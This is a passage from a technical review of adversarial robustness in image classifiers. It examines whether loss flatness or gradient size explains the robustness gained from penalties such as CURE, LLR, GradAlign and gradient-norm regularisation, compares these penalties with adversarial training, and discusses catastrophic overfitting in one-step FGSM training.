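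The networks with penalties almost certainly trained on attacked images too, which affects what we can conclude about smoothness from the comparison. Rocamora and colleagues never say so outright for CURE and LLR, but they present the table as a comparison of single-step methods, with FGSM training as the fast baseline that scores 0%. They also report in an appendix that LLR with a small weight still suffers catastrophic overfitting at large radii. This is a failure of single-step adversarial training, so it could not happen to a network that never trained on FGSM images. Their conference slides also list CURE, LLR and GradAlign as ways to overcome it.

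The experiment therefore compares one-step FGSM training plus a smoothness penalty with ten-step PGD training. Adding the penalty can make FGSM training produce some robustness when it would otherwise produce none, but still less than PGD training produces. The experiment cannot show how much robustness the penalty would produce alone.

CURE's results show the same pattern. The original ResNet-18, trained without a loss on attacked images, kept 33.70% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the version here, trained with one, kept 43.60%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found a similar rise of about ten points under PGD when they combined CURE with FGSM images. In both cases, though, the rest of the training setup changed too.

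The LLR row's 42.18% is weak evidence of whether the method that Qin and colleagues designed would have matched adversarial training on this network. To save computation, Rocamora and colleagues replaced the method's search for the worst linearity error with a single random perturbation, and squared the error there. This version probably imposes less linearity along the sharply curved directions that attacks take, but it benefited from FGSM images, which the original did not use.

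A smaller uncertainty is which direction CURE's penalty uses. The paper gives the FGSM direction, as in the original, but the slides give a random one.

### How the gap changes with the radius

Rocamora and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at many radii for ELLE, their random-point penalty. The networks trained and faced attacks at the same radius.

| Radius | CIFAR-10: ELLE | CIFAR-10: ten-step training | SVHN: ELLE | SVHN: ten-step training |
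|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 78.77% | 78.85% | 88.05% | 88.44% |
| 4/255 | 65.70% | 66.55% | 73.69% | 76.71% |
| 8/255 | 42.78% | 46.95% | 41.77% | 53.00% |
| 12/255 | 27.13% | 33.55% | 22.20% | 32.98% |
| 16/255 | 18.28% | 24.77% | not tested | not tested |

At a perturbation size of 2/255, there is practically no gap between the penalties and adversarial training. At 8/255, the gap is 4.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.2 on SVHN. Beyond that, the gap in points levels off, partly because all the scores are falling. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and much lower scores, the gap is about two points at both 8/255 and 16/255.

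The quadratic approximation predicts some widening. Doubling the length of a change doubles the slope's contribution to the loss but quadruples the curvature's, so curvature that hardly matters at 2/255 can make a one-step attack seriously inaccurate at 8/255.

When Rocamora and colleagues varied the weight on LLR, only larger weights prevented the collapse at large radii, and these lowered accuracy. GradAlign was even harder to tune. At a radius of 26/255, only one of the seven weights they tried avoided both a collapse and a network that gave every image the same label.

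### What the penalties save in training time

Speed was part of the original case for CURE and LLR, and the baseline must be chosen as carefully for comparing speed as for comparing accuracy. In Rocamora and colleagues' setup, FGSM training took 5.06 minutes, ELLE 6.29 and GradAlign 15.89. GradAlign is slow because, like CURE and LLR, it differentiates twice. Ten-step PGD training needs eleven backward passes per update, compared with two for FGSM training, so it should take roughly 28 minutes on the same machine.

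A penalty that triples the time of FGSM training still takes much less time than adversarial training with ten attack steps, but adversarial training does not always need ten. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's two-step version, which needs three backward passes, scored about a point higher at 8/255 than their combination of FGSM images and CURE. The extra attack step therefore improved robustness slightly more than the curvature penalty did, and probably took less time.

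This also weakens the comparison that earned LLR its reputation for efficiency. LLR was five times faster on ImageNet than a baseline with 30 attack steps, and the gap may be due as much to the baseline's many steps as to LLR itself.

N-FGSM needs even less computation and uses no geometric penalty. It adds random noise to each image before the single attack step. In Rocamora and colleagues' tests, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.81% at 8/255 and 20.59% at 16/255, better than every penalty in the common setup at both radii. It is less reliable in extreme settings. With a WideResNet at 26/255, its accuracy averaged only 3.31%, and adding an adaptive version of ELLE raised that to 12.22%. The penalties seem most useful in such settings, as protection against a collapse in accuracy.

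### How far adversarial training has moved since 2019

Better adversarial training has also overtaken the ImageNet results. Croce and Hein tested a ResNet-era network from 2019 that kept 27.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. In *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, the robust ImageNet models range from 26% to 64% at the same radius, and 29 of the 30 use no extra training data. LLR's 47.0% comes from an untargeted attack and would probably be lower under AutoAttack. Qin and colleagues left out their multi-targeted attack because looping over ImageNet's 1,000 classes could take days, even on 50 GPUs.

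In April 2026, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71%, from a network with 93.68% accuracy on unperturbed images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which measures how adversarial training improves with network size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images. They used 300 million synthetic images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

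The next entry is the same network with MeanSparse added, an operation that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. Its accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack but falls to 73.10%, below the original network's, under attacks adapted to MeanSparse. Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness when a component interferes with gradients.

None of the top three entries relies on a curvature or linearity penalty alone, and newer work also builds on adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) starts with a recipe that combines adversarial training with synthetic images. It reports gains from adding the internal representations of an image-generating model as a training signal.

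The current record is 21 points above LLR's 52.84%, but the record-holder is a far larger network trained on thousands of times more data than CURE or LLR used, so the gap does not measure how far flatness falls short. The small matched comparisons are better evidence of whether flatness causes robustness. The clearest of them is CURE with softplus, which comes within 3.4 points of adversarial training at 8/255 even though its penalty puts no loss on attacked images.

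## Is it the flatness or the smaller gradient that helps?

Training with CURE or LLR can reduce the loss's gradient as well as its curvature, so either change could explain why those networks are robust. The experiments that come closest to separating the two suggest that the smaller gradient matters more. Networks with fairly low curvature but large gradients were almost as fragile as ordinary ones. Networks trained only to have small gradients achieved most of the robustness that adversarial training gives, and low curvature added a few more points once the gradient was small.

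### A flat boundary with a curved loss

Neither change is the same as a flatter decision boundary, and logistic regression shows why. Its score is $s = w^\top x + b$, and it gives the correct class the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The boundary lies where $s = 0$, which is a flat plane. The loss, $-\log p$, still curves. Its gradient is $-(1-p)\,w$ and its Hessian is

$$H = p(1-p)\, w w^\top .$$

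Take an image with a score of 2 and a weight vector of length 1, then multiply the weights and $b$ by 5:

| | Original weights | Weights × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 10 |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.881 | 0.99995 |
| Gradient norm of the loss | 0.119 | 0.0002 |
| Loss curvature | 0.105 | 0.001 |
| Distance to the boundary | 2 | 2 |

The loss curvature falls by a factor of more than 90 and the gradient by a factor of more than 500, but the decision boundary is as flat as before and just as far from the inputs.

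*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) gives a formula for the curvature of a decision boundary. Let $F$ be the difference between two classes' scores, so the boundary between them is where $F = 0$. The principal curvatures at a point on the boundary are the eigenvalues of the Hessian of $F$, restricted to directions along the boundary and divided by the length of the gradient of $F$. They measure how sharply the boundary bends in each direction. A circle of radius $R$, for example, has curvature $1/R$.

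Multiplying all the scores by 5 multiplies both the Hessian and the gradient by 5, so the boundary's principal curvatures stay the same. In logistic regression these curvatures are all zero, and the loss curves only along $w$, which is perpendicular to the boundary. Conversely, if a classifier has a circular boundary and very small scores, its loss is almost flat, but the small scores don't make the boundary any less curved.

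Near real images, the decision boundaries of trained networks are nearly flat in most directions. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) measured the principal curvatures of the boundaries of two image classifiers, NiN and LeNet. The large majority were close to zero, but the boundaries clearly bent in the remaining directions. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) examined 50 correctly classified test images and found that, on average, the boundary between two test images was less curved than the boundary between a test image and an adversarial one.

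The second result suggests that adversarial examples lie behind the more strongly bent parts of the decision boundary. It doesn't show that the bending brings them closer to the original inputs, and a penalty on loss curvature doesn't directly control the bending.

### Why a straighter loss is usually a shallower one

Qin and colleagues used a standard decomposition of the Hessian to argue that penalising departures from linearity also limits the slope. The decomposition is

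$$\nabla^2 \ell = J^\top H_\nu J + \sum_i \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}\, \nabla^2 z_i .$$

Here $z_i$ are the logits, $J$ contains their gradients with respect to the image, and $H_\nu$ is the second derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits. The first part, $G = J^\top H_\nu J$, is the curvature that would remain if the logits were linear in the image. The second part comes from the curvature of the logits. The Gauss-Newton approximation keeps only $G$.

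Suppose a network has two classes and linear logits, and a change $\delta$ to the image shifts the score by $\Delta s$. To first order, the loss changes in size by $(1-p)\,|\Delta s|$, and its curvature along $\delta$ is $\delta^\top G \delta = p(1-p)(\Delta s)^2$. Both grow with $|\Delta s|$, so at a given confidence, a steeper loss is also more curved.

For any number of classes, the argument has three steps:

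1. Write the loss at $x+\delta$ as the linear prediction plus $\tfrac12 \delta^\top G \delta$ plus an error $e(\delta)$.
2. Rearrange this to show that $\tfrac12 \delta^\top G \delta$ cannot exceed $\gamma + |e(\delta)|$, where $\gamma$ is the linearity error that LLR penalises.
3. Use the form of the cross-entropy loss to turn this limit on the curvature into a limit on the slope.

The result is

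$$\left|\delta^\top \nabla \ell(x)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{p_y}\big(\gamma + |e(\delta)|\big)},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Suppose that $p_y = 0.9$, that $\gamma = 0.1$ and that $e$ is negligible. The gradient can then predict a rise of at most 0.47. The loss starts at 0.11, so with the linearity error added it cannot exceed 0.68. This is just below log 2, and the network still classifies the image correctly. In this case, a small $\gamma$ alone is enough.

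The bound is looser for images where the network gives the correct class a low probability. At $p_y = 0.2$, the same $\gamma$ allows a predicted rise of 1.0. ImageNet classifiers choose among a thousand classes and often give the right one a lower probability, which may partly explain why LLR's explicit slope term helped more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The square root also weakens the bound, because halving the permitted slope requires a $\gamma$ four times smaller.

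The error $e(\delta)$ is small only if the logits are nearly linear across the allowed region, or if they curve in a way that exactly cancels the curvature of the cross-entropy formula. In the second case, the loss can be steep and still perfectly straight. Training seems unlikely to produce such an exact cancellation around every image, but the argument does not rule it out.

The same interpretation applies to CURE. It penalises the length of $Hz$, and the Gauss-Newton part of $H$ contains the logit gradients twice, once in $J^\top$ and once in $J$. Shrinking those gradients lowers the penalty and also reduces the slope of the loss. Experiments with CURE, or with LLR's $\gamma$ alone, therefore don't test the effect of flatness at a fixed slope.

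### Penalising only the gradient

Gradient penalties are older than research on adversarial examples. Drucker and LeCun proposed one, called double backpropagation, in 1992 to help networks generalise to new data. Lyu, Huang and Liang applied the idea to adversarial examples in 2015, as did Ross and Doshi-Velez in 2017. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues list several later versions and describe the results as inconclusive, or poor on large datasets such as ImageNet.

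They tried again with a Swin Transformer and a simple objective:

$$0.8\,\ell(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_1 .$$

The constant $\sigma = 0.225$ converts the radius into the units of the network's pixel inputs. Apart from its weight, the second term is the most the loss could rise within the radius if the loss were exactly linear. A gradient-norm penalty is therefore roughly equivalent to adversarial training on a loss with no curvature. The network never trains on an attacked image, and no term in the objective measures curvature.

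They trained the network with $\epsilon = 4/255$ and tested it on ImageNet with AutoAttack:

| Training method | Unperturbed images | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training, three steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At 4/255, the penalty recovered 92% of the robustness that adversarial training gives, in 63% of the training time per batch. The gap between the two methods grew from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255. It kept growing at larger radii but stayed below ten points up to 32/255 under PGD with 100 steps. The gaps at 1/255 and 2/255 might have been larger if the adversarially trained network had trained at those radii.

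Gradient masking can't explain much of the result. A method that shrinks gradients needs an especially careful check for masking, because a network can shrink its gradients just by becoming more confident, as in the logistic regression example. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, and doubling the number of steps in its other attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also attacked the network with adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained one. The network was 63.6% accurate on these and 54% accurate under a direct PGD attack, so the attack that used its own gradients was stronger.

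The gradient-norm penalty also worked on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, a PreActResNet-18 trained with it kept 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.05% for adversarial training. That baseline is weak, since Rocamora and colleagues got 46.95% from ten-step adversarial training with the same architecture. But the penalty did slightly better than the stronger of the two published CURE networks, which scored 38.50% under the same attack. The training recipes differ too much to rank the two methods, but a penalty with no curvature term can evidently produce at least as much robustness as CURE did.

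*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different penalty. The penalty targets the few directions in which the network is most sensitive, so training needs no search for an attack. For images with 784 pixel values, removing just seven of these directions from adversarial perturbations reduced their effect by about two thirds. At large perturbation radii, however, multi-step adversarial training did substantially better.

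The gradient-norm penalty also flattened the loss, so these results don't show that a small gradient protects a network whose loss is sharply curved. The table compares averages over unperturbed ImageNet images. Normalised curvature is the size of the Hessian relative to the gradient.

| Training method | Gradient norm | Largest Hessian eigenvalue (absolute) | Normalised curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
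| Ordinary | 28.7 | about 1,000,000 | about 10,000 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 0.31 | 0.79 | 2.15 |
| Adversarial training | 0.31 | 0.75 | 2.17 |

The two robust networks are almost identical on all three measures, but their accuracy differs by 4.5 points at 4/255. The average slope and curvature at the image itself can't account for this difference.

The two networks do differ further from the original image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that, a short way towards the attacked image, normalised curvature rose more sharply in the network trained with the gradient-norm penalty than in the adversarially trained one. The penalised network's gradient then grew faster, and its loss ended up higher. They suggest that the penalty overfits to unperturbed images, the only points where it is applied.

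Applying the penalty at slightly different points did not help much. Ten more epochs of training with the penalty applied to images with added random noise raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 51.66% to 52.04%. As with GradAlign and ELLE, random points may miss the directions in which the loss has the most curvature.

### Why the penalty needs a smooth network

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues think earlier gradient penalties did badly because most networks used ReLU. To test this, they replaced the ReLUs in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with GeLU or SiLU, which are similar but smooth functions. This cut accuracy to zero, so they retrained the networks for three epochs, and did the same with the ReLU version for a fair comparison. They then trained a copy of each network for 50 epochs with each method and tested it with AutoAttack at 4/255.

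| Training method | Activation | Unperturbed images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-norm penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial training | GeLU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial training | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the gradient-norm penalty, but by only one point with adversarial training.

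A one-dimensional example shows why a sharp corner is a problem for the penalty. Suppose the loss is zero at the image and for 0.01 to its right, then rises with a slope of 10, which is the shape of a single ReLU. The slope at the image is zero, so the penalty is zero even though a steep section begins nearby. Moving the corner slightly or making the steep section less steep would not change the penalty, so gradient descent on the penalty does neither.

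Replacing the ReLU with softplus rounds off the corner. With a sharpness of 100, the slope at the image becomes 2.7. The penalty is no longer zero, and training can lower it by moving the bend away or reducing the steepness beyond it. With a sharpness of 10,000, the slope at the image is practically zero again, although the function is still mathematically smooth. For the penalty to have an effect, the bend has to be gradual over the distance an attack covers.

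CURE and LLR depend less on smoothness for this purpose, because they also evaluate the loss or its gradient at a second point, which may lie beyond the corner. CURE worked on ReLU networks, which have such corners.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the ReLU network's failure to optimisation. Its gradient jumps at every corner, so the penalty is not differentiable everywhere, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to lower it. The results support this explanation. The network's accuracy on unperturbed images fell to 17%, so training itself had broken down. If the penalty had merely missed steep sections, the network would have stayed accurate on those images and failed only under attack.

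Some of the failure may come from the training settings, since smooth networks also broke down without an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a very low initial learning rate. A weaker penalty can also work without an activation function that bends gradually. Srinivas and colleagues applied one to a network using softplus with a sharpness of 1,000, chosen to imitate ReLU. Robustness to small perturbations rose considerably, and accuracy on unperturbed images hardly changed.

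### Gradients that follow image edges

The direction of the gradient may matter as well as its length. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that in ordinary networks, the loss gradient tends to be largest in areas of the image with weak edges. The correlation between gradient size and edge strength at each pixel (both on a log scale) was −0.44. In the two robust Swin Transformers, it was +0.57, so the gradient tended to be larger where edges were stronger.

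They trained a Swin Transformer to align its gradients with image edges, to test whether this alignment is a cause or a by-product of robustness. At each step, they picked a class at random, favouring classes to which the network assigned higher probability. They rewarded a high cosine similarity between the gradient of that class's logit and a map of the edges. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so the objective did not limit the gradient's length. The network reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, which is 62% of what adversarial training achieved, and 76.80% on unperturbed images.

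They take this as significant evidence that image-like gradients directly cause robustness. But they do not report the length of this network's gradients or the curvature of its loss, and the training may have changed both. The loss gradient is a difference between logit gradients:

$$\nabla \ell = \sum_i p_i \nabla z_i - \nabla z_y ,$$

where $y$ is the correct class. If the training makes the gradients of all the likely classes point the same way, they can largely cancel, which leaves a small loss gradient. Edge alignment might therefore work partly as an indirect gradient-norm penalty.

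Two other versions failed. Training made no progress when the loss gradient itself was aligned with the edges. Aligning only the gradient's magnitude at each pixel produced edge-like maps but no robustness, because the gradient's sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel.

### Lowering curvature while the slope stays steep

Srinivas and colleagues came closest to testing flatness by itself. They measured it with normalised curvature, which they define as

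$$C(x) = \frac{\|\nabla^2 \ell(x)\|_2}{\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_2 + c_0},$$

where the numerator is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian and $c_0$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A value of 10 means that the gradient can change by about its own length over a distance of 0.1.

For a quadratic loss, a change $r$ to the image can alter the loss by at most

$$\|r\|\,\|\nabla \ell(x)\|\left(1 + \tfrac12 \|r\|\, C(x)\right).$$

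Lowering $C$ to zero removes the second term in the brackets but leaves the full contribution of the slope, $\|r\|\,\|\nabla \ell(x)\|$.

To lower $C$ without using attacks, Srinivas and colleagues changed the network's components. They proved that the normalised curvature of a whole network is limited by the curvatures and slopes of its layers, then restricted both:

- They replaced ReLU with a shifted softplus whose sharpness the network learns, and penalised the sharpness. At zero sharpness the function is a straight line.
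- They rescaled the convolutional and fully connected layers so that none could lengthen its input.
- They capped the amount by which batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, can stretch them, and penalised a high cap.

The resulting penalty depends only on these settings, not on any image, so it is less like adversarial training than CURE or LLR is.

The networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100, and the attack was PGD, with changes to each image limited to a Euclidean length of 0.2. The last column gives the share of adversarial training's robustness that each method recovered.

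| Training method | Gradient norm | Normalised curvature | Unperturbed images | Robust accuracy | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 16.1% | 0% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 17.7% | 5% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 38.1% | 76% |
| Low curvature and gradient-norm penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 42.7% | 92% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 39.0% | 79% |
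| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 45.0% | 100% |

The low-curvature network had nearly the same normalised curvature as the adversarially trained one, but its gradient was almost three times as large, and its robust accuracy was 17.7% instead of 45.0%. Softplus with weight decay, another method that lowers curvature, reduced normalised curvature to 70, but the gradient norm stayed at 18 and robust accuracy was 16.2%. This is strong evidence that lowering curvature, at least to this degree, does not make a network robust if the gradient stays large.

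The formula for a quadratic loss suggests why. With a gradient norm of 22, the slope alone can raise the loss by 4.4 over a distance of 0.2. A network that spreads its probability evenly over CIFAR-100's hundred classes has a loss of 4.6, so the network could lose nearly all its confidence on an average image even if the loss were linear.

Training with CURE gave the same average gradient norm as training with the gradient-norm penalty, and robust accuracy within a point. But normalised curvature was higher with CURE, at 116 compared with 89. In this experiment, CURE looks more like another way to shrink the gradient than a way to straighten the loss.

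Curvature still matters when the gradient is small. Adding the low-curvature components to the gradient-norm penalty raised robust accuracy from 38.1% to 42.7%, although the gradient became slightly larger. The same components did almost nothing for the steep network. The lower bound from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also predicts that curvature matters less when the slope is steep, but it overestimates the benefit for the steep network. Using the average slopes and curvatures from this experiment and a margin of 1, the bound predicts that low curvature alone would raise that network's guaranteed distance by about three quarters.

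The gradient-norm penalty gives a less clear comparison because it halved the gradient but also cut normalised curvature to a third of its ordinary value. Srinivas and colleagues explain this with the Hessian decomposition that Qin and colleagues used, in which smaller logit gradients also shrink the part of the curvature that comes from the cross-entropy formula. Their results show that lowering curvature this far was not enough, but they don't show that a small gradient would have been enough without some flattening, because none of their networks combined a small gradient with the ordinary network's curvature.

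Normalised curvature also depends partly on confidence. Dividing by the gradient cancels a change in the scale of the loss but not in the scale of the logits. In the logistic regression example, normalised curvature is $p\,\|w\|$. Multiplying the weights by 5 doesn't change the classifier's decisions, but it raises normalised curvature from 0.88 to 5.0 and lowers ordinary loss curvature from 0.105 to 0.001.

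The perturbations in this experiment were small. A Euclidean length of 0.2, spread evenly over a CIFAR-100 image, changes each pixel value by less than 1/255. Curvature contributes more over longer distances, so the low-curvature components might matter more if pixel values could change by 8/255. But a steep slope already does enough damage at 0.2, and a larger perturbation would add to it.

Results were similar under AutoAttack's targeted version of PGD. The low-curvature network scored 23.7%, the gradient-norm penalty 50.3%, the two together 52.5% and adversarial training 55.2%. Combining CURE with the gradient-norm penalty gave 60.8%, more than adversarial training, but accuracy on unperturbed images fell by 1.3 points. The adversarial training here was mild, with three attack steps at a Euclidean radius of 0.1, so the result does not show that the combination would beat a stronger baseline.

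### Curvature inside the activation function

Researchers have also varied the curvature of the activation function, usually measured by its largest second derivative. The two main studies measured robustness only in adversarially trained networks, so they can show whether low activation curvature improves adversarial training but not whether it can replace that training.

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. Activation functions with higher curvature gave the loss larger Hessian eigenvalues. The table shows accuracy under PGD at 8/255 at the end of training. Among the smooth functions, LiSHT is the most curved and SiLU the least.

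| Activation | Training images | Test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 92.27% | 47.21% | 45.06 |
| ReLU | 82.46% | 49.25% | 33.21 |
| GeLU | 65.45% | 49.31% | 16.14 |
| SiLU | 56.15% | 48.91% | 7.24 |

Low curvature nearly closed the accuracy gap between training and test images, but almost entirely by lowering accuracy on the training images. Robust accuracy on test images barely changed. On CIFAR-100, SiLU finished training 5.5 points ahead of ReLU, but early stopping removed that lead. At their best checkpoints, ReLU scored 25.91% and SiLU 25.82%. Low activation curvature seems to prevent overfitting during long adversarial training rather than make the network more robust by itself.

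The effect did not require smoothness. Singla and colleagues also tried LeakyReLU, which has a sharp corner but lets some of the negative signal through. Making the corner shallower cut the gap from 33 points to 4, and accuracy on test images stayed within a point.

The most recent study, Yu, Su and Zhu's *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), found that very low activation curvature harms robustness. They used a family of activation functions with adjustable curvature and varied the largest second derivative from below 1 to 50. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when this value was between 4 and 10, across two architectures, two datasets and three kinds of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, their best function scored 54.79%, compared with 51.37% for ReLU and 48.08% for Swish (another name for SiLU), whose largest second derivative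 is 0.5. They ran each setting only once, but Singla and colleagues found a similar effect when they made SiLU sharper. Robust accuracy on test images rose from 48.91% to 50.63% as the largest second derivative went from 0.5 to 5.

If flatness in the inputs made these networks robust, we would expect the least curved functions to do best, but the results below 4 are poor. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of capacity, because a network with nearly straight activation functions can't represent complicated patterns.

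This explanation is incomplete, since the sharper functions in the family are only rescaled copies of the gentler ones. For the version based on Swish, with sharpness $\alpha$,

$$\sigma_\alpha(x) = \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\sigma_1(\alpha x).$$

For any network that uses $\sigma_\alpha$, a Swish network can compute the same function by multiplying the weights before each activation by $\alpha$ and dividing the weights after it by $\alpha$. The two networks have the same input curvature and the same adversarial examples, even though the second derivatives of their activation functions differ. Changing $\alpha$ therefore affects which functions training tends to find but not which functions the network can represent.

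Yu and colleagues explain the decline above 10 in terms of weight-space flatness. They measured second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's weights and found the smallest values in the same range of 4 to 10. The networks they measured were normally trained, so the link to robustness in adversarially trained ones is indirect.

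## What do failures of one-step adversarial training show about local linearity?

One-step adversarial training can work for many epochs before the network abruptly loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks, a failure that researchers call catastrophic overfitting. The loss around each image usually stops being close to linear at about the same time, and penalties that keep it linear usually prevent the failure. This is good evidence that local linearity keeps the training attack accurate, but much weaker evidence that it protects the finished network, because nearly all of these experiments also train on attacked images.

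### A network that resists only its own training attack

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked the failure in a ResNet-18 that they trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It happened around epoch 23:

| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is their measure of local linearity. It compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point $x+\eta$ within the radius, and averages the cosine of the angle between them:

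$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla \ell(x),\, \nabla \ell(x+\eta)\big)\big].$$

A value of 1 means the two gradients always point the same way, and a value near 0 means they are almost perpendicular. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above that under FGSM, so a single step worked almost as well as many. Afterwards, the two attacks moved images in unrelated directions.

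FGSM is guaranteed to find the worst allowed change if the sign of each gradient entry stays the same throughout the allowed region, even if the gradient isn't constant. Moving any pixel value further in the direction FGSM chose then always raises the loss, so the maximum lies at the corner that FGSM jumps to. If some signs flip along the way, FGSM is no longer guaranteed to find the maximum.

Suppose that a classifier has two classes and that its cross-entropy loss along the FGSM direction is $0.5 + 0.4\sin(\pi t)$, where $t$ is the fraction of the radius covered. The loss rises at first, so FGSM takes a full step to $t=1$, where the loss is back at 0.5 and the classifier is still correct. At $t=0.5$ the loss is 0.9, and the classifier is wrong because the loss is above $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. An attack with steps of a quarter of the radius would find this mistake in two steps. FGSM training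 doesn't evaluate the loss there, so its objective doesn't penalize the peak.

The attack starts out accurate because untrained networks are fairly linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a random network with one convolutional layer has an alignment of at least 0.5, in the limit of many filters and many image patches. Their ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85 before training. An untrained network classifies no better than chance, so high alignment alone is little evidence that a network is good.

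### How one filter can ruin the attack

The collapse can also happen in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with a single convolutional layer of four small filters, at a perturbation size of 10/255, and it collapsed around epoch 6. One of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that responds when a pixel differs from its neighbours and so also amplifies pixel noise. Its weights, and the weights that carried its output forward, grew much larger than those of the other three.

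On an unaltered image, this filter's output was negative at most positions, so the ReLU blocked it. A little random noise made the output positive at nearly half of all positions, each of which then contributed to the gradient. Suppose the filter is active at 1% of positions without noise and 50% with it, and every position has equal weight. The cosine between the two gradients then can't exceed $\sqrt{0.01/0.5}$, or about 0.14.

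Setting the filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about where it had been before the collapse, so that one filter had caused most of the nonlinearity. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report the altered network's alignment but not its accuracy under attack, so the experiment doesn't show that robustness returned. They could not find individual filters that caused the nonlinearity in deep networks, so they used a penalty on the whole network.

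### GradAlign penalises direction and ignores size

FGSM needs the signs of the gradient to hold across the radius. If the cosine between two gradients is exactly 1, one is a positive multiple of the other and all their signs agree. GradAlign therefore penalises the shortfall from 1:

$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla \ell(x),\, \nabla \ell(x+\eta)\big)\big],$$

and training minimises the loss on FGSM images plus $\lambda\Omega$.

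The GradAlign penalty uses the cosine between two gradients, which doesn't depend on their lengths, so making the loss ten times steeper leaves the penalty unchanged. The linear classifier from earlier sections, with weights of ±0.05, has a penalty of exactly zero because the gradient of its loss, $-(1-p)w$, points the same way at every image. Yet an FGSM step of 8/255 fools it. The penalty stays at zero however large the weights are, even though the loss is curved.

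For this classifier, GradAlign does guarantee that FGSM finds the worst allowed change. Training on FGSM images would then lower the worst-case loss and make the classifier more robust, but GradAlign alone would leave it unchanged. This probably helps explain why Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no significant gain in robustness when they used GradAlign without attacked images.

GradAlign worked well with attacked images. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, averaged over five runs, under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. It includes two older penalties, also combined with FGSM training.

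| Training method | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM and gradient-norm penalty | 46.69% | 13.64% |
| FGSM and CURE | 47.25% | 25.38% |
| FGSM and GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Two-step PGD and GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At 8/255, all three penalties prevented the collapse and ended within a point of each other, too close to rank on 1,000 test images. At 16/255, GradAlign was 3.5 points more accurate than CURE under attack but four points less accurate on unperturbed images. The gradient-norm penalty's results had a standard deviation of 11 points across runs, so some runs had probably collapsed and others had not.

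Andriushchenko and Flammarion think GradAlign did better than CURE because it ignores the size of the gradient. That is plausible, because CURE also rewards smaller gradients, which FGSM doesn't need to be accurate and which may make the network less able to fit the data. They also found that replacing GradAlign's random point with the FGSM point made little difference.

The two-step results are the most informative about linearity. The GradAlign penalty helped only when the training attack would otherwise have stopped working. At 16/255, where two-step training often collapsed, adding GradAlign raised average robust accuracy from 9.92% to 29.80%. At 8/255, where two-step training did not collapse, accuracy went from 48.43% to 47.76% with GradAlign. On SVHN, GradAlign raised the average from 14.30% to 31.26% at 12/255, where the averages suggest that some two-step runs had failed, but it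 gave no gain at 8/255. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, and GradAlign slightly lowered robust accuracy at all three.

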